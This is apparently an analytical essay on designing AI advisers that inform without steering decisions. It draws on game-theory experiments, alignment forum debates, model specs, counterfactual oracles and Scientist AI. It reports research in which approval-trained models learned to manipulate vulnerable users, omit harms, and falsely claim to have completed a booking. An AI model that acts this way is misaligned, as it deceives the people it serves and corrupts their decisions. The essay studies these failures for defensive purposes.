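As the theory predicts, commitment raised the amount of information when receivers could not verify messages and lowered it when they could. Senders also changed their behaviour within a round. At 80% commitment with unverifiable messages, their announced rules scored 0.43 and their secret revisions 0.02. With verifiable messages, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.99 because senders who saw a red ball wanted to prove it. Receivers seem to have understood the difference, since they barely responded to the announced rule at 20% commitment and responded strongly at 100%.

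Under full commitment, messages conveyed more than twice as much information when they were verifiable, although the theory predicted no difference. The theory's predictions were least accurate in this case. The hospital might therefore benefit from making its adviser's messages verifiable even if it could also bind the adviser to a rule.

Earlier cheap-talk experiments, which Fréchette and colleagues review, found that senders tell more of the truth than the equilibrium predicts and that receivers trust them too much. In disclosure experiments, senders tend to make the opposite error, revealing less than they should if receivers held silence fully against them. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react,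 which they predicted accurately on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had left out, at least without repeated feedback. Fréchette and colleagues also cite failures of unravelling outside the laboratory, in nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades.

Unravelling won't help much if the committee treats missing evidence as average evidence. According to an article on the economics site VoxEU, policymakers should help customers interpret silence. The hospital could help the committee do so by telling it which subjects the adviser looked into but left out of its report.

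### What language models do

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put language models in the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. They told each model the value of *ω* to six decimal places, its own bias and both sides' payoffs, then asked it to send one short message. They tested eight models, with 39,569 calls in total.

Across the four biases tested, the models' messages revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much about *ω* as the most informative equilibrium predicts. At a bias of 0.04, they averaged 0.91 on a scale where 1 means the message reveals *ω* completely, compared with 0.33 for that equilibrium. These averages exclude Llama 3.3, which broke the required message format too often.

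The models exaggerated by a constant amount equal to their bias instead of becoming vague. If the evidence supported equipping 50% of beds, a model with a bias of 0.04 would typically report 54%. At the smallest bias, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the sum of the true value and the bias. A committee that had learned the offset could subtract it to recover the true value, but one that took the report at face value would equip exactly as many beds as the adviser wanted.

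Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Telling them how many intervals the equilibrium contained had a large effect on the four reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. With that information, these four stated a correct equilibrium interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four models almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues caution that the formula for the intervals is probably in the models' training data, so they may have recalled it rather than worked it out.

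The results are weak evidence of honesty, because openness was also the better strategy. The receiver was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages, which learned to remove the exaggeration. Against this receiver, a model with a bias of 0.04 has an expected loss of 0.0016 if it exaggerates transparently and 0.0148 if it reports in four intervals. When the researchers gave models the number of intervals, their losses rose in 29 of 32 comparisons. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that nothing in their study shows what these models would do when vagueness is the better strategy.

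The benchmark is even weaker evidence about an adviser trained to persuade, because its models had no practice at the game and no chance to learn from a reader's reactions. The paper cites earlier work by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents learned the same game by trial and error and tended to reveal less as their bias grew. The benchmark also gives the sender a single number to report, so it doesn't test how an adviser would choose five findings out of 40.

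Mahmud and colleagues study a problem closer to the hospital's. In their game, the sender knows several facts and can omit any of them, and the receiver can pay to check some of them. Five leading models played the game as job applicants, insurance claimants and used-car sellers, with instructions that set out their goals. They shifted between fabrication, exaggeration and omission as the receiver's ability to check claims changed. Models that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers, so the hospital shouldn't assume that a persuasive model would also be good at interpreting another adviser's report.

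### Limiting how far one report can move the reader

In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a reader who believes the adviser is aligned with probability *α*. An aligned adviser reports its true belief, but a misaligned one might send anything, so the reader prepares for one that tries to make the decision as bad as possible. They prove that the reader's best policy is to set a *trust region*, a range of beliefs that the reader accepts as reported. If a report falls outside the region, the reader acts as though it had heard the closest belief on the region's edge.

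Suppose the committee equips a share of beds equal to the probability that the device is good, and its loss grows with the square of its error. For this example its prior is 0.5, and an honest adviser's belief is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Dworczak and Smolin's solution then gives a trust region of

$$0.5 \pm \frac{1-\sqrt{1+\alpha-2\alpha^2}}{2\alpha}$$

If the adviser is 90% likely to be aligned, the region runs from 0.24 to 0.76. The committee would equip 60% of its beds after a report of 0.60, and 76% after a report of 0.95.

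A count of 1,000 reports shows why the edge falls at 0.76. An aligned adviser sends 900 of them, and about 214 of these are above 0.76, with an average of 0.88. A hostile adviser sends the other 100. In about 50 of those cases, it believes the device is probably bad, with an average belief of 0.25 that it is good, and it does the most damage by claiming to be confident that the device is good. Together, these 264 high reports justify an average belief of 0.76.

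The region narrows to between 0.36 and 0.64 if alignment is 75% likely, and widens to between 0.08 and 0.92 if it is 99% likely. If alignment is 50% likely or less, the committee should ignore the adviser. Dworczak and Smolin show that in problems with many possible states, advice can be worth using even when alignment is much less likely.

Because the committee can only buy or refuse, it should either follow the adviser completely or ignore it. With the original prior of 0.3, equally serious mistakes and an adviser that knows whether the device is good, the committee should follow the adviser only if it is more than 70% likely to be aligned. A committee that always refuses is right 70% of the time, while one that follows the adviser is right whenever the adviser is aligned and, in the worst case, wrong whenever it isn't. If a bad purchase were four times as serious as a missed good one,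 the adviser would have to be more than 90% likely to be aligned.

The committee needs willpower to keep to the 0.9 standard for buying discussed earlier, but not to keep to this policy. If it expects the worst from a misaligned adviser, acting on the trust region is still its best choice after it has read the report.

The harder problem is estimating *α*, which Dworczak and Smolin take as given. Their worst case is also more pessimistic than the hospital's, because an adviser that only wants a sale has no reason to exaggerate a device's faults. A committee that knew the direction of its adviser's bias could trust the warnings and discount only the praise. The committee would also need a probability, either stated by the adviser or worked out from the five findings. For radiology, Dworczak and Smolin suggest treating an AI's near-certain diagnosis as strong evidence but waiting for follow-up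 tests or another doctor's judgement before treating it as decisive.

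## Choosing messages without regard to the decision they produce

A trust region protects the committee from a bad report but doesn't stop the adviser from writing one. Under outcome-blind selection, the adviser ranks the possible reports on features such as accuracy, relevance and clarity, sends the highest-ranked one, and accepts whatever decision follows.

The device's 40 findings make 658,008 possible five-finding reports. Let *S*(*m*) be the score that report *m* earns on its features, and let *d*(*m*) be the decision the adviser expects it to produce. An adviser that also wants a sale sends the report with the highest value of

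$$S(m) + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[d(m) = \text{buy}]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 if the committee would buy and 0 if it wouldn't, and *λ* is the weight the adviser gives to a sale. For an outcome-blind adviser, *λ* is zero. Such an adviser would send the same report even if all its predictions were reversed while the findings stayed the same, so that it now expected every report it had thought would sell the device to prevent a sale.

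The adviser can score findings by how much they bear on the decision, as long as it treats evidence for and against buying alike. A finding about deaths can score higher than one about the colour of the casing because it matters more to the purchase.

### The Petrov case

In September 2018 Stuart Armstrong described a situation in which an adviser seems unable to avoid deciding the outcome. It centers on Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

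In Armstrong's version, Petrov thinks the attack pattern looks unlikely and has decided not to report it. His corrigible AI asks whether he needs advice, and he requests documentation on how detection computers malfunction. The AI has time to start with only one of two introductory texts, and it can predict what he will do after each response it could give. If it shows him text A, he will warn his superiors and perhaps set off a nuclear war, but he won't if it shows him text B. If it says that it cannot answer, he will also warn them, because the conversation has disrupted his thinking.

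Silence would not have affected Petrov's decision, but the AI gave up that option when it offered to help. The hospital's adviser could end up in the same position. Without a report, a committee with a prior of 0.3 would refuse the device. If the committee commissions a report and the adviser then declines to write one, members will wonder why, and their guesses may change the vote.

One commenter suggested that the AI predict what Petrov would have told it to do if it had asked him about such a situation when he was under no pressure. The hospital can ask the committee in advance, so it doesn't need a prediction. Another commenter suggested that the AI tell Petrov its texts are inconclusive, which is more useful than saying it can't answer. But when a radar expert calls a signal inconclusive, the listener learns something about the signal, and a cautious officer might become more confident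 that it was a glitch.

The fullest reply argued that the AI should choose between the texts on the same grounds as Petrov would. He would judge whether a text was accurate, whether it got to the point, and whether it appealed to his sympathies in a way he approved of. He wouldn't prefer text A because it leads to a warning, since if he already knew which decision he wanted, he would have no reason to read anything. The commenter argued that all real deliberation works this way. People choose how to think a question through and accept the conclusion they reach, and someone who picks the conclusion first has stopped deliberating.

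Another commenter argued that the AI's foresight does no harm by itself. If the AI couldn't predict Petrov's reaction, nobody would object to its picking the more informative text, and Petrov's decision is still his own even if something could predict it. The problem is the AI's use of the prediction, because it is then choosing whether there will be a warning. The commenter wondered whether ignoring a known fact would require an unusual decision procedure, but the reply was that the AI only needs to base its choice on other features.

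This seems right for the hospital. A good adviser can often guess how the committee will vote, and making it worse at guessing would also make it worse at explaining. But the committee has to trust that the adviser hasn't come to treat "clear" and "relevant" as meaning "persuasive". Whether it has depends on how developers train it.

### When the criteria run out

Armstrong doubted that Petrov's preferences about texts were any more consistent than his preferences about missiles. If his preferences about texts conflict, the AI has to decide which ones count and impose that choice on him. Armstrong expected either a random walk, in which each message pushes the reader in an arbitrary direction, or steady pressure from something hidden in the definition of a good text.

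Suppose the committee votes with the majority of the five findings it reads. About 40% of the 658,008 possible reports would lead it to buy, although the full evidence is narrowly against. If the criteria leave several reports tied for first place and the adviser breaks the tie without regard to the vote, the committee buys about 40% of the time. If the adviser gives even a tiny weight to making a sale, it needs only one favourable report among those tied. If the tied reports are treated as random draws from all possible reports, the adviser can sell the device 64% of the time with two tied reports, 92% with five and 99% with ten. Criteria that leave many reports tied are therefore much more dangerous when the adviser isn't outcome-blind.

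A random walk also does less damage over time than repeated pushes in one direction. If 100 reports each shift the committee's attitude to new technology by one point in a random direction, the total shift is typically about 10 points, compared with 100 if an adviser pushes the same way every time. Armstrong thought his own technical proposals could at best turn an AI's manipulation into a random walk, but he still considered them useful as training wheels for AI advisers.

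Pressure hidden in the selection rule is harder to dismiss. Suppose 12 of the 18 favourable findings come from formal trials, but only 6 of the 22 unfavourable ones do, because most complaints come from maintenance logs and nurses. A rule that admits only trial evidence seems rigorous and makes no reference to the vote. Yet if the adviser picks five of the 18 trial findings without regard to which side they support, the committee will buy about 82% of the time. The person who wrote the rule may have steered the committee even though the adviser did not.

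The commenter who proposed judging texts by their features did not accept that the result would be arbitrary. The commenter argued that people often think about problems without knowing the answer, and that they are under strong pressure to get it right even though they don't pick an answer and work backwards. This is a good reply when careful thought tends to lead to one answer. It is weaker for the committee's choice of criteria, because careful people could reasonably disagree about how much a nurse's complaint should count against a trial.

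Armstrong's billionaire, described earlier, has this problem when he wants to give money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes one good. His valet could direct him towards charities with low administrative costs, charities that help people nearby, or charities for animals, and all of these would fit what he already cares about. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that whether this is acceptable depends on the valet's reason. The valet could emphasise administrative costs because the billionaire is frugal, but not because they make charities easier for the valet to evaluate. Shah thought the valet would ideally list the approaches it expects would convince the billionaire and ask which he would endorse. The hospital's adviser could similarly show the committee how "trials only" and "all sources" would change the kinds of evidence it sees. The committee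 should choose between these rules before anyone knows which one favours the device.

### Ignoring a foreseeable disaster

Armstrong also objected that an AI following a rule to ignore outcomes will ignore even terrible ones. He compared the rule to failed safety proposals that are based on what sounds good locally and don't account for whether it could cause extinction. The only version of corrigibility that made sense to him was one in which the AI explicitly considers what people's preferences will become and tries to minimise rigging of the process that forms them.

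For many dangers, the hospital can fix this by improving its criteria. Suppose the adviser ranks findings by their average effect on patients, and a rare fault that could electrocute someone comes sixth, too low to be reported. A rule that every report must include any risk of death would require the adviser to report it. That rule is still outcome-blind, because it depends on what the finding is about and applies whether or not the committee would then buy.

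Criteria of this kind don't help when the danger comes from how the reader reacts. A true finding about false alarms might lead the committee to switch off the monitors it already has. In Petrov's case, too, text A is not dangerous until he acts on it. If an AI foresaw that showing him text A would lead to nuclear war, few people would want it to do so because text A was slightly clearer.

The hospital could allow an exception for grave and irreversible harm, provided the adviser states its concern openly and separately from the five findings. The exception would have to be narrow, or an adviser biased toward a sale could describe every refusal as a danger to patients. Armstrong's objection is much weaker for ordinary purchases, where the worst result is a wasted budget or a missed improvement. The hospital can also consider outcomes when it writes the criteria, by checking what reports they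 would have produced for past purchases. It only has to stop the adviser from considering outcomes when choosing findings for the current purchase.

### Can an adviser explain without caring what the reader concludes?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects outcome-blindness in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, though he thinks it has considerable merit and fits people's intuitions about manipulation well. He wants advanced AI to discover important truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. He argues that an AI can't successfully explain something new and unintuitive unless it cares whether the listener understands. A good explainer notices where people are confused and works out how to clear up the confusion, which means choosing messages for their effect on beliefs, and these are entangled with desires.

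The hospital would be worse off without such an explainer. Suppose that on a given day 2 in 100 patients deteriorate, and the device catches 90% of them but also raises an alarm for 10% of the others. Stating just those two rates would be accurate and brief, but many readers would conclude that an alarm is usually right. For every 100 patients, the device would produce about 1.8 true alarms and 9.8 false ones, so 84% of its alarms would be false. An adviser trying to help the hospital understand the device would add this figure, even knowing that it makes a purchase less likely.

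Such an adviser still behaves differently from one that wants a particular decision. Suppose the committee raises its threshold for buying from 0.5 to 0.8. Under the optimal rule worked out earlier, an adviser that wants sales would cut its rate of favourable reports on bad devices from 3/7 to 3/28, because favourable reports issued at the old rate would no longer persuade the committee. An adviser that wants the committee to understand the false-alarm rate has no reason to change its explanation. It would also correct a misunderstanding just as readily whether it made the device look worse or better than it is.

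The separation fails when the belief in question settles the decision. If the adviser tries to give the committee an accurate probability that the device is worth buying, moving that probability past 0.5 amounts to selling the device. It is therefore safer for the adviser to aim to help the committee understand particular matters, such as alarms, prices and upkeep, and leave the overall verdict to the committee. Even then, the adviser needs a rule for which misunderstandings to correct first. If the committee has ten misunderstandings and there is time to correct five, an adviser could steer the decision by correcting only those that hurt its case.

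A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed a similar division, in which AI systems could try to influence beliefs on questions people have asked them while ignoring the consequences of those beliefs. The commenter's example was an AI helping its developer write the rules for AI behaviour. The AI could explain the relevant considerations but shouldn't frame them to get the rules it prefers. If it thought the developer was heading for a mistake, it could leave an open note saying why. The commenter conceded that this would sacrifice some quality but thought that answering the questions people ask would do a huge amount of good.

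Byrnes has a further worry about any such rule. People tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. An AI with a strong goal of its own could likewise push people gradually towards that goal while classing everything it said as helpful counsel. A rule about how to choose findings is less vulnerable to this than a general instruction not to manipulate, because the committee can write the rule without defining manipulation.

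### Honest advisers with bad judgement

Outcome-blindness also doesn't protect users from an adviser that is wrong. Wei Dai's honest system, which overrates certain kinds of argument and explains them very well, could choose its messages without regard to what its user decides. In the hospital, it might always rate trials as better evidence than nurses' reports and teach the committee to do the same.

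In the discussion with Paul Christiano, Wei Dai asked whether such a system should defer to its user's original views or current ones. Christiano chose current views. Dai pointed out that nothing would then bring the user's views back after a mistake, so small errors in the AI's understanding of how people want to be influenced could compound. Users with little idea of how they want their values to develop would end up with whatever values the AI's habits led them to.

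Christiano replied that people who deliberate alone also make moral errors, and that his goal was for AI to help them in the way they want to be helped. He agreed that Dai had identified open problems but considered them less urgent than alignment. Dai asked only for an adviser as competent in moral philosophy as in persuasion, not an infallible one. The practical danger for the committee is repetition, because one report from an adviser with poor judgement may lead to one bad purchase, but ten years of such reports could change what the committee regards as good evidence.

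### Penalising influence instead of ignoring it

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a stopgap that penalises an AI for changing people's values at all. As Byrnes describes it, the proposal compares a person's values after the AI acts with what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms adopted it because he had no formal way to tell good influence from bad, and he acknowledged that it would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the drawback was more serious, because plain facts can change what people want, though he later said he may have overstated this. For example, a committee that reads how false alarms exhaust nurses may come to care more about staff workload.

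This is almost the opposite of outcome-blind selection, since the AI has to predict the effect of every message so that it can avoid influencing the decision. If the penalty covered decisions as well as values, it would lead Petrov's AI to choose text B, because he would not have reported the attack if left alone. Text B is the right choice only because his first judgement was right. If he had been about to report the attack, the same penalty would have favoured text A. In the hospital, a committee left alone refuses every device. Full disclosure makes 30 good purchases in 100 possible, and the penalty would count each of them as undue influence.

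Byrnes considers a better baseline, the conclusion a person would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, but has no idea how to train an AI to aim at it. One of his commenters describes another baseline, based on work by the Alignment Research Center. The AI considers the future people who would result from all the messages it could send, and sends one that they approve of on the whole, instead of asking only the person who received the message. A report that persuaded only its own readers would fail this test. The commenter thinks the idea could go badly wrong with very capable systems, partly because the choice of message depends on how much weight each possible future gets.

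None of this has been tested much. Harms's wider proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal had led to essentially no experiments by October 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms.

### What published rules ask of AI advisers

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic instructs them not to create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Anthropic also describes influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. These rules exclude a hospital report that makes mixed evidence look unanimous. They apply less clearly to an adviser that picks, from several balanced reports, the one most likely to produce a sale.

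The 2025 editions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, came closer to a rule about aims by barring models from steering users in pursuit of their own agenda. They counted selective emphasis and omission as steering. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover.

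In *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), the research organisation Forethought offers draft wording for such documents, which it calls exploratory and very tentative. The draft tells an AI not to push users towards any particular view or decision. But it lets the AI hold views about what is good for the user and society, raise considerations it thinks important, and make a recommendation if the user asks and has given enough context. If a consideration doesn't answer the user's question, the AI should say that it is raising a separate point.

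In one of Forethought's examples, a senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritise, and wants ones that can pass and will be popular in the senator's state. The ideal answer recommends bills on those criteria, then separately mentions a pandemic preparedness bill that would score badly on both but could matter enormously. In another example, an executive at OpenAI asks how to divide computing power between teams. The AI says it leans towards giving more to alignment research, and discloses that this is partly because doing so would benefit society.

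Under this approach, the AI may raise a point in the hope of changing the decision, so its selection isn't outcome-blind. The approach relies on the user being able to see the attempt and discount it. That makes it a reasonable way to handle open recommendations, but the coin-flip trial suggests that these may be a smaller problem than the earlier choices of method.

Forethought's draft also suggests that, before challenging how a user has framed a decision, the AI should ask whether the user would thank it "either now or in hindsight". Hindsight is a risky standard because an adviser's influence can change how the user later judges the advice. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person would be glad to have been brainwashed. Similarly, a committee that bought the device because of a one-sided report may well be grateful for the advice. The hospital would do better to ask the committee what it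 wants from a report before the adviser writes one.

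## Training an adviser with no stake in the reader's decision

Outcome-blind selection requires *λ*, the weight an adviser gives to making a sale, to be zero. Developers can't set *λ* directly in a language model, because the weight the model gives to readers' decisions results from training. Training on readers' approval can easily produce a nonzero weight. Researchers have proposed three kinds of training meant to avoid this.

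### What a model learns from approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved safely in nearly all their tests. In each round of training, it talked with simulated users, who gave it a thumbs up or down, and the researchers then made the highly rated replies more likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and rated the conversation more highly if they went ahead. Although nobody had asked it to, the model learned to steer these users by leaving out the bad consequences.

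The model also learned which users to steer. In a therapy setting where only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging a harmful habit, it identified those users from hints about their character and encouraged the habit, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxic language and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear).

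The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to change the therapy model's behaviour but improved its test scores. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, though in one case it only made the steering subtler. In that case, the model's tool for booking trips kept failing, and users gave poor ratings when told about the error. The model trained without the filter falsely told users it had made the booking, while the one trained with it learned to talk them out of the trip.

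The researchers simulated the users and built the flaws into the users' feedback. The experiment therefore shows what approval training can produce, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

Approval may not be the main source of ordinary sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy in three small open models at each stage of training. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after the next stage, training on preferences between answers. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Evidence about pretraining, the earliest stage, is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026)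 cites one study that found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, and another that did not find it in OpenAI's pretrained models.

These results don't rule out the more serious concern about approval training, because the models that Yang and colleagues studied learned from fixed sets of better and worse answers, while the model in the earlier experiment was repeatedly rewarded for whatever worked on its own users. But the results do suggest that leaving approval out of training isn't enough to produce a disinterested adviser, since a model that imitates human writing may learn from that writing to please people.

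### The counterfactual oracle

Rewarding accuracy seems safer than rewarding approval, but it also rewards predictions that make themselves come true. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system rewarded for predicting share prices. It might predict that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough investors trust the prediction, the company goes bankrupt and the system earns the full reward.

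*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to remove this incentive. An *oracle* is an AI system that can act only by answering questions, and a *counterfactual oracle* earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. Suppose the hospital asks how many patients will deteriorate unnoticed next month. The oracle writes down a number, *o*. With some small probability, an *erasure* then occurs. The answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic system waits a month, records the true number *F*, and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero and its episode ends before the staff read the answer. Its reward is

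$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o)$$

where *I*ᴱ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and *S* is the score. Nothing that readers do can raise this reward, so the oracle has no reason to influence them.

The score has to be a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the oracle does best on average by stating its true expectation of *F*. For any strictly convex, differentiable function *g*, Armstrong and O'Rourke use

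$$S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F - o)\,g'(o)$$

If the oracle expects *F* to average *m*, the slope of its expected score with respect to *o* is (*m* − *o*)*g*″(*o*). This is positive when *o* is below *m* and negative when *o* is above it, so the best answer is *m*. Choosing *g*(*o*) = *o*² amounts to penalising the squared error. Other penalties can make the best answer differ from the expected value. For example, if there is a 60% chance of no unnoticed cases and a 40% chance of 30, the expected number is 12, but an oracle penalised in proportion to the size of its error would do best to answer zero.

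An answer that nobody reads can't affect *F*, so the oracle reports what it expects to happen if its answer stays hidden. Hospitals often want this kind of warning. Suppose 12 patients would deteriorate unnoticed without a forecast, and each predicted case leads staff to add checks that prevent half a case. The counterfactual oracle predicts 12, and the added checks reduce the number of missed patients to six. An oracle scored on what happens after people read its answer would predict eight, the only forecast that comes true (12 − 8/2 = 8), and the staff would miss two more patients. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes the general point that people who ask about risks want predictions that defeat themselves.

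The same property makes the oracle's forecasts wrong when people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecasts, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to zero. If people did read them, each company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts, but not on forecasts that people read. It learned to predict 6 for the company that earned 6 when nobody read the forecast, but that company earned 7.8 when people did. An oracle scored on the actual profit would have predicted 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would have been correct, and it would have raised the company's profit by 75%.

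The design fails if people consult a second oracle whenever the first one's answer is hidden, because the first oracle then predicts what will happen when people read the second one's forecast. In the company example, it would predict 0.7 × 6 plus 0.6 times that forecast. If the second oracle reasons about the first in the same way, both settle on 10.5, and the prediction is self-fulfilling again. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid anyone to ask another oracle the same question after an answer is hidden. That rule would be hard to enforce in a hospital where all the staff have chatbots on their phones.

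Holtman proposes a version in which the erasures happen only in the oracle's planning. The oracle works out which answer would be most accurate if readers saw a blank screen, then shows that answer to real readers. The hospital therefore receives every answer, but the oracle never observes what people do after a blank screen. It would have to infer this, perhaps from occasions when they received an answer to an unrelated question. Second oracles cause problems for this version too.

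The main limitation for the committee is that it can ask only questions whose right answer an automatic system can measure. The oracle must have no way to tamper with the measurement. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people actually test the treatment when an erasure occurs. The hospital could ask how many false alarms the device would raise in a month, provided it was willing to install one on trial whenever an erasure occurred. With an erasure rate of 2%, it would run a trial for one such question in 50, and the oracle would learn only from that one.

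Unlike the low-bandwidth oracle in the same paper, which has to choose from a short list of answers, the counterfactual oracle can answer many questions at once and at any length, with the scores added together. It can supply forecasts for a report, but it can't choose which five of the 40 findings to include, because no measurement will ever show which five belonged there.

### Rewarding only some of an action's effects

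Some systems can't be trained without contact with people, because their work is dealing with them. A news recommender, for example, is rewarded when readers click, and it can get more clicks by making their tastes easier to predict. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing the part of such a system's reward that comes from changing people.

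They call any part of the world a *delicate state* if it is both hard to write a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are one example, and the committee's opinion of the device could be another. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if controlling it would help the system earn more reward. In a diagram of causes and effects, this incentive can exist only where a chain of arrows runs from the system's action, through that thing, to the reward. An adviser that earns a commission has such a chain because its report affects the committee's opinion, which affects the sale.

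A *path-specific objective* removes that chain when calculating the reward. The designer chooses a default action *ā*, and then calculates the reward for each possible action *a* as though the delicate state *Z* had developed the way it would have under the default. For a single decision, the system maximises

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad U(a, Z_a)$$

Suppose the adviser earns up to 5 points for how well its report covers the evidence, and 10 for a sale. A one-sided report earns 3 points for coverage and leads to a sale, totalling 13. A representative report earns 5 and doesn't lead to a sale, so ordinary training favours the one-sided report. The designer could choose "send no report" as the default, after which the committee would refuse the device. Neither report would then earn points for a sale, so the representative report would score higher, with 5 points to the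 other's 3.

Max Harms's proposal, described earlier, would penalise an adviser for changing the committee's values, whereas a path-specific objective only removes the reward for such changes. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is worth 1 point and the short route 10, but someone is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route, because its reward for any plan is calculated as if the person were still in the way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route.

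Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives any amount of fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove.

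Their main experiment shows what happens without it. In a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, small neural networks recommended articles, and copies of the best networks periodically replaced the worst. Users who clicked became more active, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but still let the networks increase loyalty by serving users well. Three versions of the path-specific objective, each with a different default, slowed but did not stop the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the topics they already liked.

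An earlier method, which moved the recommenders to new groups of users at every step, had the same problem. At first it slowed their learning, which reduced drift, but it eventually made them more accurate, and drift increased.

The committee's opinion may not be very stable either. The "trials only" rule described earlier would push the committee towards buying, and a path-specific objective would not prevent this, because the adviser isn't aiming at the sale.

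Unlike fetching ice cream, advice helps people by changing what they believe. If the designer treats all the committee's beliefs as delicate, the adviser gets no credit for being understood, but if only the final verdict is delicate, the adviser can still earn credit for any explanation that determines that verdict. Farquhar and colleagues call choosing what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision. The designer also needs a causal diagram of the situation and a way to observe people's beliefs. A simulation is usually needed too, because experiments can't identify these effects over more than one time step without further assumptions.

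### Consequence-invariant training

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want training to ignore the consequences of a system's answers altogether. Their design, Scientist AI, centres on a *predictor* that takes a question and returns a probability. They set out requirements and proofs for it but haven't built it.

The first requirement is that the training data attribute claims to their sources. If a manufacturer's brochure says that the device cuts deaths by a fifth, the data must record that the manufacturer said so, along with the source and date. That the device cuts deaths is a separate statement, and the predictor assigns it a probability. Bengio and colleagues intend the predictor to learn to explain such writing instead of continuing it, so that it doesn't imitate people's goals and sales pitches. For the same reason,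 they don't start from an existing language model. This approach addresses the worry raised by Yang and colleagues' results, but nobody has shown that it works.

The training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that follows from a broad prior and a fixed collection of data. The training loss is zero only when the predictor matches that target exactly. Training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what would happen if people used its answers, whether the outcome would be good or bad. This also rules out choosing between two saved versions of the predictor by comparing their errors on forecasts that people have already acted on, since one version might have the smaller error because its forecasts influenced what people did. The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, and later events can enter the data for a future training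 run as ordinary records.

Bengio and colleagues also state the ban mathematically. Roughly, if the prior treats two possible futures as interchangeable, then swapping them must make no difference to how training treats a predictor. One of their examples is a counter that moves left or right at each step. Its chance of moving right equals whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so checking accuracy would never reveal a predictor steering the counter. The symmetry rules out some steering. If a predictor with this symmetry favours moving right at −5, it must favour moving left by the same amount at +5, so it can't bring the counter to +3 from both sides. It could still bring the counter to zero, the centre of the symmetry. Training that respects the symmetry also doesn't guarantee that every predictor it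 produces will have it.

#### Self-fulfilling predictions

The counterfactual oracle predicts a world that never sees its answer. Bengio and colleagues instead want a released prediction to remain correct after people have read it. If *q* is the probability that the system announces for a statement *y* in context *x*, the condition is

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde Q(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

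where *Q* is the predictor and the "do" term means that the system announces *q*. The same condition applied to the company example gives 10.5, where the counterfactual oracle says 6. For the patients who deteriorate unnoticed, it gives eight instead of 12. Which answer is more useful depends on whether the hospital wants to know what will happen or what it needs to prevent.

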